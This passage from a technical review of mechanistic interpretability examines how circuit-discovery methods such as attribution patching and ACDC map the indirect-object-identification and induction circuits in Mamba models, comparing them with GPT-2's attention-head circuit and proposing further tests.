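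The averaged version is still in common use. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) recommend it as the default in CircuitKIT, a software library they describe in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They have tested the library's most stable methods on transformers from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

### The search for the smallest circuit

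The scores only rank the edges. To get a circuit, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso keep the highest-ranked edges, give all the others their corrupted values and measure accuracy. They use a binary search to find the smallest number of edges that reaches 85%. The search starts with about half the edges, then tries fewer if the circuit passes and more if it fails. Searching through 1,225 edges takes about 11 tests.

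The search reliably finds the smallest circuit only if accuracy rises steadily as edges are added. Some edges make the right answer less likely, so accuracy could pass 85%, fall below it and pass it again, and the search might then return the larger circuit. The search also tests only circuits made of the top-ranked edges, so it would miss a smaller circuit in which two low-ranked edges replace ten high-ranked ones.

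### ACDC and its cost

ACDC avoids the approximation by patching every edge. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe it as an automated version of what researchers had been doing by hand:

1. Start at the output node with all edges in place.
2. Give one incoming edge its corrupted value and run the model.
3. If the result gets worse by less than a chosen threshold, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
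4. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node back.

Each test requires a forward pass on the whole set of prompts. For mamba-370m that would be 1,225 passes, or 24,500 with separate tokens. Conmy and colleagues found that the metric and the threshold strongly affected the circuits ACDC produced, and in one case so did the order in which they tested the edges. ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the right answer, such as GPT-2's negative name-mover heads.

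The original metric is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the full model's. The basic form of EAP can't use it because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the model runs unpatched. The gradient there is also zero, so every edge would score 0, which doesn't happen with the logit difference.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used the order that Syed and colleagues recommend, running EAP first and then ACDC on what remains. They took the EAP circuit with 85% accuracy and added edges inside each layer for the separate convolution slices, the SSM and the gate. They then ran ACDC with a threshold of 0.0001, which is a ten-thousandth of the difference between clean and corrupted behaviour if the threshold applies to the normalized logit difference.

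The resulting circuit had 88% accuracy on prompts held out from the search and an average normalized logit difference of 0.84. With such a low threshold, ACDC removes few edges that help. The researchers explain that accuracy rose because most of the edges it removed had been lowering performance, which means EAP had included some harmful edges in the circuit.

In this run, ACDC kept the edges for the one-position shift, although it could have removed them. This agrees with the slice experiment on layer 39 but doesn't independently confirm it, because the search used the same kinds of prompt and corruption.

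### Separate scores for each token

Ordinary EAP sums an edge's scores over all tokens. If the edge from layer 10 to layer 20 scores 0.3 at "Lucas" and −0.3 at the second "Isaac", the total is 0 and the edge looks useless. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's positional EAP omits this sum and gives each edge a separate score at each token. Like patching one token at a time, this requires prompts whose names fall at the same positions.

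The positional circuit has many edges in the early layers and few in the last ones. The embedding sends at least one name to 40 of the 48 layers, and layer 0 sends at least one to 38 of the 47 layers after it. Nearly every layer before 39 then sends every name to layer 39, using 184 of the 195 possible edges (39 layers times five names). Layers 41 to 47 receive no names directly from the embedding or layer 0, and only four of them receive layer 39's output at the last token.

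"Sending a name" here means only that the circuit includes the edge at that name's token, whatever information the edge carries. The pattern still fits the researchers' view that many early layers add information to a name's vector at the name's own position, and layer 39 then uses the combined result. Layer 15, whose cross-talk was in every minimal set, looks ordinary in the published lists of edges.

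Layers 28 to 35 are harder to interpret. At some names, several of them receive input from one another instead of from the embedding or layer 0. At n4, for example, layers 28 and 30 send output to layer 32, which sends output to layer 34. At n5, layer 29 sends output to layer 31, and layers 28 and 31 send output to layer 34. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso say that these layers "seem to be involved in a complex circuit" but don't explain it.

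Layer 34 receives input at n4 but connects to layer 39 at the next token, "and", so some of the routes appear to stop at n4. Layer 34 might use its own convolution or SSM to move information about the repeated name forward by one token.

The graph can't confirm this because each of its edges stays at a single token. Any movement of information between tokens happens inside a node, so the graph doesn't show it. The transformer method in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) has edges from one token to another and scores them by patching an attention head's queries, keys and values. An equivalent for Mamba would need edges from a layer's input at one token to its output at later ones.

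### Edges that do nothing

The published lists also contain some edges that can't contribute to the circuit. For example, layer 28 has an edge to layer 39 at n1 but receives no input at n1 from any node in the circuit. Every edge outside the circuit carries corrupted values during testing, so layer 28's whole input at n1 is corrupted. The tokens before n1 are the same in both prompts, so they can't supply the clean name either. Layer 28 must therefore produce exactly its corrupted output at n1, so including its edge to layer 39 makes no difference.

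The same argument applies to the edges at n1 from layers 1, 5, 32 and 34 to layer 39. EAP selects such edges because it scores each one separately. In the full model, layer 28 does receive the name, so its output differs between the two runs and its edge gets a score, whether or not the edges that supply layer 28 will also be in the circuit.

Only five inert edges can be identified by simple logic, a small part of the total. Others may have very little effect, as seems to be the case for the 13 edges out of layer 39 at earlier tokens. Running ACDC on the positional circuit would probably remove many of these, since it tests each edge with the rest of the circuit in its current state, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso ran it only on the version without positions.

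### How many edges remain?

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso don't state how many edges any of their circuits has. They show the circuit without positions and the one from ACDC as matrices of dots. For the positional circuit, they list most of the edges in words, and these add up to roughly 540, of which about 200 lead into layer 39. This is a lower bound, because the figures show further connections among the middle layers.

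The share of possible edges that a circuit contains depends heavily on what counts as a node. The table compares the positional circuit with two GPT-2 small circuits from Conmy and colleagues: the IOI circuit that researchers had found by hand, and the circuit that ACDC found for Greater-Than, a task in which the model completes a date range with a year later than the first.

| Circuit | What a node is | Possible edges | Edges kept | Share |
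|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than, found by ACDC | an attention head or an MLP | about 32,000 | 68 | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI, found by hand | an attention head or an MLP | about 32,000 | 1,041 | 3.3% |
| mamba-370m, IOI, each token counted separately | a layer at one token | 24,500 | at least about 540 | 2.2% or more |
| mamba-370m, the same circuit with tokens merged | a layer | 1,225 | at least about 130 | 11% or more |

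The same mechanism looks denser when the nodes are larger, so the last row does not show that Mamba's IOI circuit is three times as dense as GPT-2's. For example, if two transformer layers have 12 attention heads each and a task uses a single connection between one head in each layer, the circuit has 1 of 144 possible edges when the nodes are heads, but 1 of 1 when they are layers.

Edge counts can differ even for the same circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hand-found IOI circuit 963 edges instead of 1,041. Such differences can arise because the original study described the circuit as groups of heads, which later researchers had to convert into edges.

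### Is the circuit sparse?

The evidence for sparsity in mamba-370m is fairly weak. The circuit has about 2% of the 24,500 token-level edges, but about 5,000 of those 24,500 always score zero. Edges before n1 score zero because the clean and corrupted prompts are identical there. The embedding's edges at tokens other than names also score zero, as do edges into the final output anywhere except at the last token. The circuit has closer to 3% of the remaining edges.

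The circuit also includes every layer before 39, or about the first four fifths of the model. In the deletion experiment, however, the model could lose about half of its layers with little loss of accuracy. The two results are compatible if many layers help slightly and the remaining layers can compensate for any that are removed, but a circuit that includes nearly every layer is not sparse in the usual sense.

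Each node is a whole layer with 2,048 channels. An edge between two layers transmits all 1,024 numbers that the earlier layer adds to the residual stream at a given token. The graph would look the same whether the mechanism used a handful of channels or most of them.

The circuit's sparsity also depends on the accuracy target. The full model is right on about 96% of the prompts, so a circuit at 85% makes nearly four times as many errors. If a few strong edges account for most of the accuracy and many weak ones account for the rest, going from 85% to 96% could require far more edges than reaching 85%. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso don't report how circuit size grows as the target rises.

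The claim that the effects are concentrated has better support. When the researchers plotted each edge's effect, the strongest were so much larger than the others that they had to cap the colour scale at 0.1, and then at 0.05, to make more edges visible. The task may therefore depend mainly on a few edges, with many minor ones needed to reach 85%.

### How far to trust the scores

The edge scores are approximations. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) later studied the error in such approximations across five families of transformer language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma and Llama. They traced most of the error to nonlinear steps downstream of the patched component, not to the component itself. In three of the families, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times the component's own curvature, and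 the two were almost uncorrelated.

These figures don't carry over directly to Mamba, but similar errors seem likely there because its layers multiply several quantities that all depend on the input. In an earlier example, a channel with a fixed step size wrote (x_1 + x_2) × x_1 to its memory. Doubling the input from (1, 1) to (2, 2) raised the amount written from 2 to 8, a change of 6. A linear estimate based on the slope at (1, 1) gives a change of only 4.

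Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score to flag such cases: the size of the approximation's next term, which comes from the curvature, divided by the size of the linear estimate. Here the next term is 2, so the score is 2 / 4 = 0.5, meaning the estimate could be off by about half its own value. Adding the term to the estimate gives 4 + 2 = 6, which is exact here because the function is quadratic. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a multi-step version of this correction reduced the error by up to 82%.

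Integrated gradients would also correct the estimate in the example, since the slope rises evenly from 4 to 8 and averages 6. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used integrated gradients for the circuit without positions, so its scores should be more accurate than those of basic EAP. They show the EAP scores alongside the true effects that ACDC measured, but they don't report how closely the two agree.

The test that a circuit has to pass can be misleading, even with better scores. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that EAP, ACDC and two related methods had found for four tasks in transformers, including IOI. They judged each circuit by KL divergence and by how often it gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the lower KL divergence matched fewer of the model's answers.

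The researchers attribute this partly to the corrupted values outside the circuit. The components inside still compute normally, but on inputs they would never get in the full model, and a circuit can score well because it happens to work on those inputs. When they restored some of the original values, 96 of 100 selected cases reversed.

The binary search on mamba-370m targets accuracy directly, so a misleading KL score can't affect it. But the circuit still has to work with corrupted values around it, so the search may favour edges that help it stay accurate despite them.

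### One circuit or several?

Using a single graph for IOI also means assuming that the model handles all the prompts the same way. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) tests this by tracing a separate circuit for every IOI prompt in several transformers. The circuits fell into groups that matched the format of the prompt. For example, one of GPT-2's name-mover heads received markedly different signals depending on whether the first clause mentioned the indirect object before or after the subject.

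The three-name prompts for Mamba have six arrangements of names, and the EAP scores are averaged over many prompts. If the model uses one set of edges when the answer is at n1 and another when it is at n3, the averaged scores would include both, and the resulting circuit would look larger than the one used in any single prompt. This may partly explain why layer 39 has edges from nearly every layer at every name. Searching for a circuit separately for each arrangement would test this.

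However, circuits with different edges can still use the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues found circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using copying prompts made of either common or rare tokens. The circuits had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger, but edges found with one token group also worked with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most token groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuit's performance. The study didn't test differences between token positions, which are the main interest of the positional graph for Mamba.

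Makou and colleagues suggest running a search several times and keeping only the edges that appear in most of the results, which would be a practical test for mamba-370m. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso publish only one positional circuit, so readers can't tell which of its edges, including the densely interconnected ones between layers 28 and 35, a second search would find again.

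## Whether Mamba has counterparts of GPT-2's name-mover heads

Layer 39 of mamba-370m resembles GPT-2's name-mover heads in that it moves the answer to the last token position. But name-mover heads are defined by which tokens they attend to and by copying those tokens, and nobody appears to have published tests of whether layer 39 does the same. The related-work section of *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (June 2026) mentions only one IOI analysis of Mamba, by Ensign and Garriga-Alonso.

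The evidence for the other roles in GPT-2's circuit is uneven.

| Role in GPT-2 | Closest match in Mamba | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | layer 39's convolution, which moves each name to the next token | supported, but as a step before storage |
| Duplicate-token | some layer before 39, possibly layer 15 | movement of information between tokens supported; marking of repeated names conjecture |
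| Induction | the induction circuit in mamba-130m | use in IOI untested |
| S-inhibition | none identified | conjecture |
| Name-mover | layer 39 | delivery of the answer supported; selection and copying untested |
| Negative name-mover | connections that lower the right answer's score | untested |
| Backup name-mover | none identified | conjecture |

### What makes a head a name mover

Wang and colleagues first used path patching to measure the direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 small on the output. A patched head could affect the output through the residual stream and the MLPs, but not through other attention heads. Patching any of three heads in layers 9 and 10 caused a large drop in the logit difference.

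They then found that, over 500 samples, the more these heads attended to a name, the more they raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. Finally, they computed the copying score from the heads' weights and found that the heads would copy almost any name they attended to.

A head that copies names isn't necessarily a name mover. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classifies heads by their weights, without running them on sentences. It finds that all three name-mover heads in GPT-2 small copy names, but so do 21 others. Only six of those 21 are among the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found, and the other 15 have no name-copying role in the published circuit.

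### What layer 39 is known to do

Layer 39 stores the names, and swapping one of them changes the model's answer. The swap tests everything between layer 39's memory and the output, so the result is consistent with layer 39 copying names but doesn't establish it. If a researcher inserts "Daniel" and the model answers "Daniel", layer 39 may have written the name in a form that the output can use directly, or it may have written something that layers 40 to 47 convert into a name.

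The positional circuit that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found includes both routes, but they don't report how much of the effect takes the direct one.

Wang and colleagues at Fudan came closer to a direct-effect test with their IOI experiment on mamba-130m, which showed that a name can get from one layer's memory to the output without entering another layer's memory. But the experiment doesn't show that the layer selects the right name. A layer that passed on both names equally would give the same result, since patching either one would change the difference between them.

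### How to run the missing tests

The direct effect is the easiest to measure. A model's last step multiplies the residual vector by an unembedding matrix, which contains one vector u for each token in the vocabulary. Because the residual vector is a sum of layer outputs, each layer's share of the logit difference is

direct contribution = o · (u_Lucas − u_Lauren)

where o is the vector that the layer adds at the last token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this direct logit attribution. (The model rescales the residual vector before the last step, so the researcher has to apply the same scale to o.)

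Suppose o is (0.8, −0.2), u_Lucas is (2, 1) and u_Lauren is (0.5, 1). The contribution is 0.8 × 1.5 + (−0.2) × 0 = 1.2. If the full logit difference is 3, layer 39 supplies 40% of it directly. A contribution near zero would mean layer 39 passes information to later layers but doesn't write the name to the output itself.

A copying score is harder to define for Mamba than for GPT-2. A GPT-2 head applies the same value and output weights to every sentence, so Wang and colleagues could calculate what it would copy. In layer 39, the writing, forgetting, reading and gating all depend on the text. A researcher could run an ordinary prompt, hold those quantities at their values, and change only the content that the layer stores after one name. That content would then affect the layer's output linearly. The researcher could insert the average vector for each of many names and check whether that name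 ranks among the top five tokens. Other layers would need the same test, because a high score would not distinguish layer 39 if most layers achieved it.

The last test examines which earlier tokens layer 39 uses. For each earlier token, the layer has 2,048 weights, one per channel, and averaging them could be misleading. For example, if one channel has a weight of 0.8 and a stored value of 1, and another has a weight of −0.8 and a stored value of −1, each contributes 0.8 to the output, but their average weight is zero.

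A better measure would be each earlier token's contribution to the layer's output, multiplied by u_Lucas − u_Lauren. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses a similar measure for transformers, scoring each head by what it contributes to the answer's logit from each position instead of by how much it attends to that position.

*LaTIM* (2025) presents a method for measuring how much one token influences another within Mamba. On a copying task, its maps matched the copied tokens to their sources more clearly than a map of Mamba's implicit attention did. The paper also applies the method to a 370-million-parameter Mamba fine-tuned for German-to-English translation, so model size shouldn't be an obstacle. Because of the one-position shift, the peak for "Lucas" in layer 39 should appear at the following "and".

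Such a map would still need a causal check. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* illustrates this with Mamba-2, which groups its channels into heads that share a step size. The paper selected heads whose step size responded strongly to the marker that begins a text. Disturbing their step sizes changed the model's loss by at most 0.16 nats (units of log-probability), while suppressing their output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. A different set of heads, which overlapped very little with the first, had at least as large an effect. If some channels in layer 39 put most of their weight on "Lucas", the researcher should therefore patch both those channels and others for comparison.

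### Finding the repeated names

In mamba-370m, the counterpart of GPT-2's duplicate-token heads would be whichever layer before 39 marks the second mentions, possibly layer 15.

This layer may send a different kind of signal from GPT-2's duplicate-token and induction heads, which mostly transmit the position of the first mention. When Wang and colleagues altered that position signal in the heads' output, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

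The averages for n1, n2 and n3 are interchangeable, which suggests that layer 39's memory doesn't record a name's place in the opening list. If it doesn't, a signal about position would be of little use there. Mamba's signal would then probably identify the name itself, or mark the second mention as a repeat without pointing to the first.

A researcher could look for such a mark by comparing two kinds of prompt. In one, "Lauren" appears in the opening list and again at n4. In the other, the name first appears at n4, with the same neighbouring words. Averaging the difference over many names would remove most of what is specific to each name and leave the effect of repetition. The first layer whose output contains this difference would be a candidate for the duplicate-token role, and adding the difference to a name that isn't repeated would test whether the model uses it. Because the neighbouring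 words are the same in both prompts, the convolution alone couldn't produce the difference.

### Excluding the repeated names

GPT-2 excludes the repeated name by redirecting the name-mover heads' attention. Mamba could exclude it at several points, and measuring each token's contribution to layer 39's output would help identify which.

| Where the model excludes "Lauren" and "Isaac" | What first mentions contribute at the last token | What second mentions contribute |
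|---|---|---|
| in layer 39's memory, by subtraction | all three names rise about equally | "Lauren" and "Isaac" fall |
| in layer 39, when the last token reads the memory | "Lucas" rises most | little |
| in layers 40 to 47 | all three names rise about equally | little, or a mark that later layers use |

The first two possibilities both depend on earlier layers. For subtraction, those layers would have to mark the second mentions before layer 39 stores them. For a selective read, they would have to bring information about the repeated names to the last token. The seven layers that give layer 39 name-dependent input at that token might do this.

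Other research suggests that a recurrent memory can support a selective read. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) studied hybrids, which combine recurrent and attention layers. In one task, the model is given statements of the form "the ball belongs to Alice" and "Alice is in the garden", then asked where the ball is. It has to work out "Alice" and then use her name to find "garden".

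Kale and colleagues copied the residual vector at the last token from one story into another. They arranged the stories so that the model would answer with one place if the vector carried a finished answer, another if it carried a name to look up, and a third if it carried the position of a fact. The vector acted mainly as a name to look up, and attention layers did most of the looking up. But in four of the seven hybrids they tested, recurrent layers after the last attention layer also used the name to retrieve a fact from memory. Writing a different fact into that memory multiplied the odds of the corresponding answer by 1.3 to 2.7.

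This is encouraging for the idea of a selective read in layer 39, although the effect was modest and the models also had attention. A similar experiment would work on mamba-370m. The donor prompt could list "Daniel, Mark and Paul" and repeat the last two, which makes "Daniel" the answer. The researcher would copy the residual vector that enters layer 39 at the last token into the prompt about Isaac, Lucas and Lauren:

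- If the model answered "Daniel", earlier layers had already brought the answer to the last token.
- If it answered "Isaac", the vector carried an instruction to choose the first name in the list.
- If it still answered "Lucas", the memory or the later layers made the choice without an instruction from the last token.
- If it preferred none of the names, the original vector may have carried the names to avoid, which the donor's vector lacks.

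### Backup and negative roles

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso offer backup behaviour only as a possible explanation of one small effect, and they don't identify a component that takes over.

Some evidence suggests that layer 39 as a whole has no backup. GPT-2 small does almost as well without its three name-mover heads, but mamba-370m can't do the task without layer 39. The comparison is imperfect because the GPT-2 experiment removed three heads and left the other heads in the same layers working. In Mamba, the backup could be among layer 39's own channels. A researcher could check this by disabling the channels with the largest direct effect and measuring whether the direct effects of other channels increase.

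The boundary between regular and backup components isn't fixed in GPT-2 either. After Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI for three epochs, one backup head behaved like a name mover, and its direct contribution to the logits rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

ACDC removed some connections in mamba-370m that had been lowering performance. These connections might act as negative name movers, which find a name and lower its logit specifically, or they might just add noise. A negative copying score would distinguish the two, as it did in GPT-2.

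### Does GPT-2 follow the published algorithm?

When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 on texts that repeat both names, it still preferred the right name in most cases, though the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. Their summary implies that GPT-2 simply removes every repeated name, but doing so would have left it with no answer for these texts.

An informal experiment in August 2026 repeated the answer in a less prominent place, comparing prompts such as "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to" with copies that had "Cedar Park" instead of "Mary Park". Over 128 pairs, the repetition lowered accuracy only from 95.4% to 94.5% and the logit difference by an average of 0.23. The duplicate-token heads responded strongly to the extra "Mary", but the S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John".

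This conflicts with the summary more than with the circuit, in which the S-inhibition heads attend to the subject's second mention. A name in a place name may repeat without being considered for exclusion, while a name that is the subject of its own sentence is more likely to be excluded. The experiment used eight templates and no patching, so it can't establish the cause.

The same ambiguity affects the work on Mamba, because the repeated names in the three-name prompts are also the givers. Putting "Lucas" in the name of the office would be a simple way to separate being repeated from being the giver.

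The 26 heads also may not fully account for GPT-2's behaviour. Variengien, a co-author of the GPT-2 study, later applied causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with values from other inputs wherever a proposed explanation implies that the change shouldn't matter. He allowed many paths into the circuit but kept only the direct interactions between heads inside it. The model retained 22% of its logit difference, with very wide variation, compared with 87% in the original evaluation. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths, but that many other paths also matter.

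Averages can also hide failures on particular sentences. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) found that the IOI circuit's output can differ greatly from the full model's even on the original type of prompt, with some of the worst cases in romantic contexts. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* reports that GPT-2 small itself preferred the wrong name in 1.3% of about 9 million test sentences, all with the names in one of the two possible orders.

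GPT-2 medium, a larger transformer, seems to use a similar circuit with some changes. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found all the same types of component there, but one negative head may lower the subject's logit directly. This could exclude a name at the output without changing where any other head attends. Layers 40 to 47 of mamba-370m could do something similar.

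### Much smaller circuits for the same task

A model may not need to divide the task among different kinds of heads, as GPT-2 does. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny transformers on a symbolic version of the task. Each sequence has a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, and a marker where the model has to give the other name. The vocabulary has six names, so only 60 sequences are possible. The models had an eight-dimensional residual stream and no MLPs or normalisation.

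A one-layer model with a single attention head gave each of the two names a probability of about 0.5. With two heads and the same number of parameters, the model solved the task perfectly. One head's output was closest to the sum of the vectors for the right and wrong names, and the other's was closest to the right name minus the wrong one. For the sequence "John Mary Mary", the calculation is approximately

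(John + Mary) + (John − Mary) = 2 × John

The wrong name cancels out when the model adds the two outputs, so the model doesn't need an equivalent of GPT-2's S-inhibition heads, which direct the name-mover heads' attention away from "Mary". Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated because those models learn many tasks at once.

He also trained a tiny transformer with two layers and one head in each on the same 60 sequences, and the change in architecture led to a different circuit. When he removed the first layer's output from the second head's queries, accuracy fell by about 100%, so the second layer depended on the first for where to attend.

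The sequences are much simpler than English sentences, and training covered every possible one, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model could handle new cases. It's also unclear whether two heads would be enough for three names. But cancellation would suit Mamba, because its recurrence adds new terms to a running memory. If layer 39 subtracts the second mentions, Mamba doesn't need a counterpart of the S-inhibition heads.

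## The induction circuit in Mamba

Four of the heads in GPT-2's IOI circuit are induction heads. In induction, the model reads a sequence of the form A B … A and predicts B. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) uses the song lyric "I missed you so bad I missed you so" as an example. The transformer in that study predicts "much" after the first "so" and correctly predicts "bad", the word that followed the first "so", after the second.

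Induction also works on random tokens, where knowledge of English doesn't help the model. This makes it a cleaner test of memory than IOI, and the evidence for it in Mamba is more complete.

### The two-head circuit in transformers

In many transformers, two attention heads in different layers perform most of the work. In the lyric, A is "so" and B is "bad".

1. At "bad", a previous-token head attends to the token before it and adds information about "so" to the residual stream. The vector at "bad" then contains both words.
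2. At the second "so", an induction head in a later layer attends to "bad", because the key at that position contains "so" and matches the query. The head copies "bad" to the output.

The induction head has to come after the previous-token head because it can only match what that head has already written. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* starts from the hypothesis that the induction head's key depends on the previous-token head, while its query and value come directly from the tokens at their own positions.

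### Which layer holds the pattern?

Wang and colleagues at Fudan looked for a counterpart in mamba-130m, using path patching on 128 random sequences per condition. The two occurrences of A were 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 tokens apart. An invented sequence with a gap of 8 illustrates the method:

"lamp river green chair seven cloud paper north lamp"

Here A is "lamp", B is "river", and the model should continue with "river". The corrupted sequence replaces "river" with another word, such as "stone".

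The researchers first patched each layer's SSM state just before the second A, after "north" in the example. By then the state contains everything the layer has kept from the first eight words, but nothing from the second "lamp". They blocked routes through the other layers' SSM states and measured the average change in B's logit. Patching lowered the logit by an average of more than 1 for at least one gap in three of the 24 layers.

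| Gap | Layer 12 | Layer 17 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.63 | −9.65 | −2.02 |
| 16 | −0.54 | −8.09 | −1.81 |
| 32 | +0.79 | −8.73 | −1.48 |
| 64 | −2.18 | −10.16 | −0.99 |
| 128 | −1.94 | −8.44 | −0.66 |

Layer 17 matters most. Even its smallest drop in B's logit, 8.09, reduces the odds of B by a factor of more than 3,000 relative to any token whose logit stays the same. The effect is nearly as large at a gap of 128 as at 8, so this layer can retain the pattern for over a hundred tokens. Layer 20's effect shrinks by two-thirds over the same range, perhaps because it retains the pattern less well.

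Wang and colleagues describe the layers other than 17 and 20 as mostly irrelevant. This slightly understates layer 12, whose effect is larger than layer 20's at the two longest gaps. The study gives no margins of error, and layer 12's effect changes sign between gaps, so it could reflect noise or a second route that matters only over long distances. Among the remaining layers, the largest change in either direction is a rise of 1.32.

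Unlike the logit difference, this measure uses only B's logit, so a patch that lowered every logit would look like a loss of induction. Such a drop is unlikely here because the patched values come from a normal run on a nearly identical sequence.

### Where A and B come together

Layer 17's state before the second "lamp" depends on its SSM inputs at all the earlier tokens. Wang and colleagues patched those inputs one at a time and found that the effect came from the token after B, which is "green" in the example. Patching the input there lowered B's logit by 9.13 to 16.84. At A, at B and at the second and third tokens after B, the change was never larger than 0.52. (One passage in the paper places the merging of information at B itself, but the results put it one token later.)

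Oddly, at a gap of 32, patching this single SSM input lowered the logit by 16.84, while patching the entire state lowered it by only 8.73, even though the state includes that input's contribution. The researchers don't comment on this. The difference may arise because they drew new random sequences for each experiment, or because changes at later tokens in the corrupted run partly cancel the effect.

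The SSM input at "green" comes from the convolution, which combines "green" with the words just before it. "River" enters through slice −1 and "lamp" through slice −2. The researchers patched the values that enter the convolution, first with B changed and then with A changed. The table traces the example backward through the circuit, and its numbers are averages over the random sequences.

| Value replaced in layer 17 | Word changed in the corrupted sequence | Change in B's logit at a gap of 8 | Range over all gaps |
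|---|---|---|---|
| SSM state after "north" | "river" | −9.65 | −8.09 to −10.16 |
| SSM input at "green" | "river" | −9.69 | −9.13 to −16.84 |
| convolution input at "river" | "river" | −9.11 | −9.11 to −15.17 |
| convolution input at "lamp" | "lamp" | −8.27 | −8.27 to −11.35 |

The table lists the events in order from bottom to top. At "green", the convolution combines "lamp" and "river", and the SSM writes the result into its state. The state keeps this result from "chair" to "north". At the second "lamp", layer 17 reads the state, and its output raises the logit of "river".

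The convolution patches also test whether an earlier layer has combined the two words, as a previous-token head would. If one had copied "lamp" to the position of "river", changing "lamp" would alter layer 17's input at "river", and patching that input should matter. The effect of patching there ranged from a drop of 1.5 to a rise of 0.72, far less than at "lamp" itself. Layer 17's own convolution does most of the combining, though earlier layers may contribute a little.

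Information about B therefore enters the state one token late, just as names do in the IOI experiments.

### How the second A retrieves B

The last row of the table is the best evidence that A works as a label for B. In that experiment, "river" is the same in both sequences, and only the word before it changes. The model still stores "river", but the second "lamp" retrieves it less well.

This would happen if B_t acts as a label on each stored item and C_t as a query for one label, as in the possible reading mechanism for layer 39 of mamba-370m. If "table" replaced the first "lamp", layer 17 would store "river" under a label that doesn't match the second "lamp".

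A consistent drop of 8 or more suggests that the cause is the broken match between the two occurrences of A. If the layer were just storing "river" more weakly after some words than after others, the replacements should be no worse on average than the originals, because the words are random.

The evidence for the reading step is less direct. Wang and colleagues don't report changing the second A, and they don't patch B_t and C_t separately from the stored content. So the Mamba study has no equivalent of the separate tests for keys, queries and values in transformers.

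Mohan and colleagues take a different approach and reach a less favourable conclusion about Mamba. They compare its recurrent states at matching positions in repeated sequences and find them very similar, which they interpret as Mamba recognising the pattern. They conclude that Mamba needs longer contexts than a transformer before induction emerges, and that induction gets stronger as the context repeats.

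This evidence is correlational. The states after the two occurrences of "lamp" could be similar because the layer has just processed the same word. The researchers also point to the growing size of the states, but the length of the text alone could cause that growth. In Wang and colleagues' sequences, B appears only once before the model has to predict it, and patching the state at a gap of 8 still has a large effect. Repetition may strengthen induction in Mamba, but the model can use a single earlier occurrence.

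### Is it the same algorithm?

Wang and colleagues claim that Mamba and transformers use the same induction algorithm. At a general level, both circuits approximate one calculation. At each token t, they add up contributions from earlier tokens s:

output at t = sum over s of (token s) × (match between token s−1 and token t)

If the match is 1 for identical tokens and 0 for different ones, only B remains in the sum. Both architectures combine each token with the one before it and later use the current token to look up the right pair. The short convolution corresponds to the previous-token head, and reading the SSM state corresponds to the induction head.

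Mamba's circuit matches a transformer's less closely in the details. A transformer needs two layers for the two steps, while layer 17 of mamba-130m does both. A transformer also combines the pair at B, but Mamba combines it at the next token.

The difference in storage probably matters most in practice. Unlike a transformer, layer 17 must fit all its pairs into one fixed-size state, and it must store them before later tokens determine which pair is needed. In the example, it may also store "river" with "green", "green" with "chair" and so on.

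*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* calculates what this costs in a simplified, linear version of the architecture. If D is the width of the model and N the number of memory entries per channel, reliable recall of F pairs from a vocabulary of V tokens requires

N × D to grow in proportion to F × log V

Twice as many pairs therefore need twice as much memory. Squaring the size of the vocabulary also doubles the memory needed, because log V² is 2 log V. With too little memory, the pairs interfere with one another and the model starts to retrieve the wrong token. So even if the two architectures use the same algorithm on a short sequence, they can behave differently on a long one.

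The similarity is also only limited evidence of convergence. When the second "lamp" arrives, a recurrent model can't go back to the first one to check what came next. It must already have stored "river" in a form that "lamp" can retrieve, so it almost has to pair the two words in some way before storage and do some kind of lookup afterwards. A transformer has other options, such as finding the first "lamp" and then attending to the next position.

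Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't quantified the similarity. They took the transformer circuit from earlier research and report no path patching of induction in Pythia-160M, their comparison transformer.

### Key-value recall in small models

Other researchers have trained small models specifically for associative recall, which is induction with a fixed format. The model reads a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and has to give the matching value. For example, after "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is "3".

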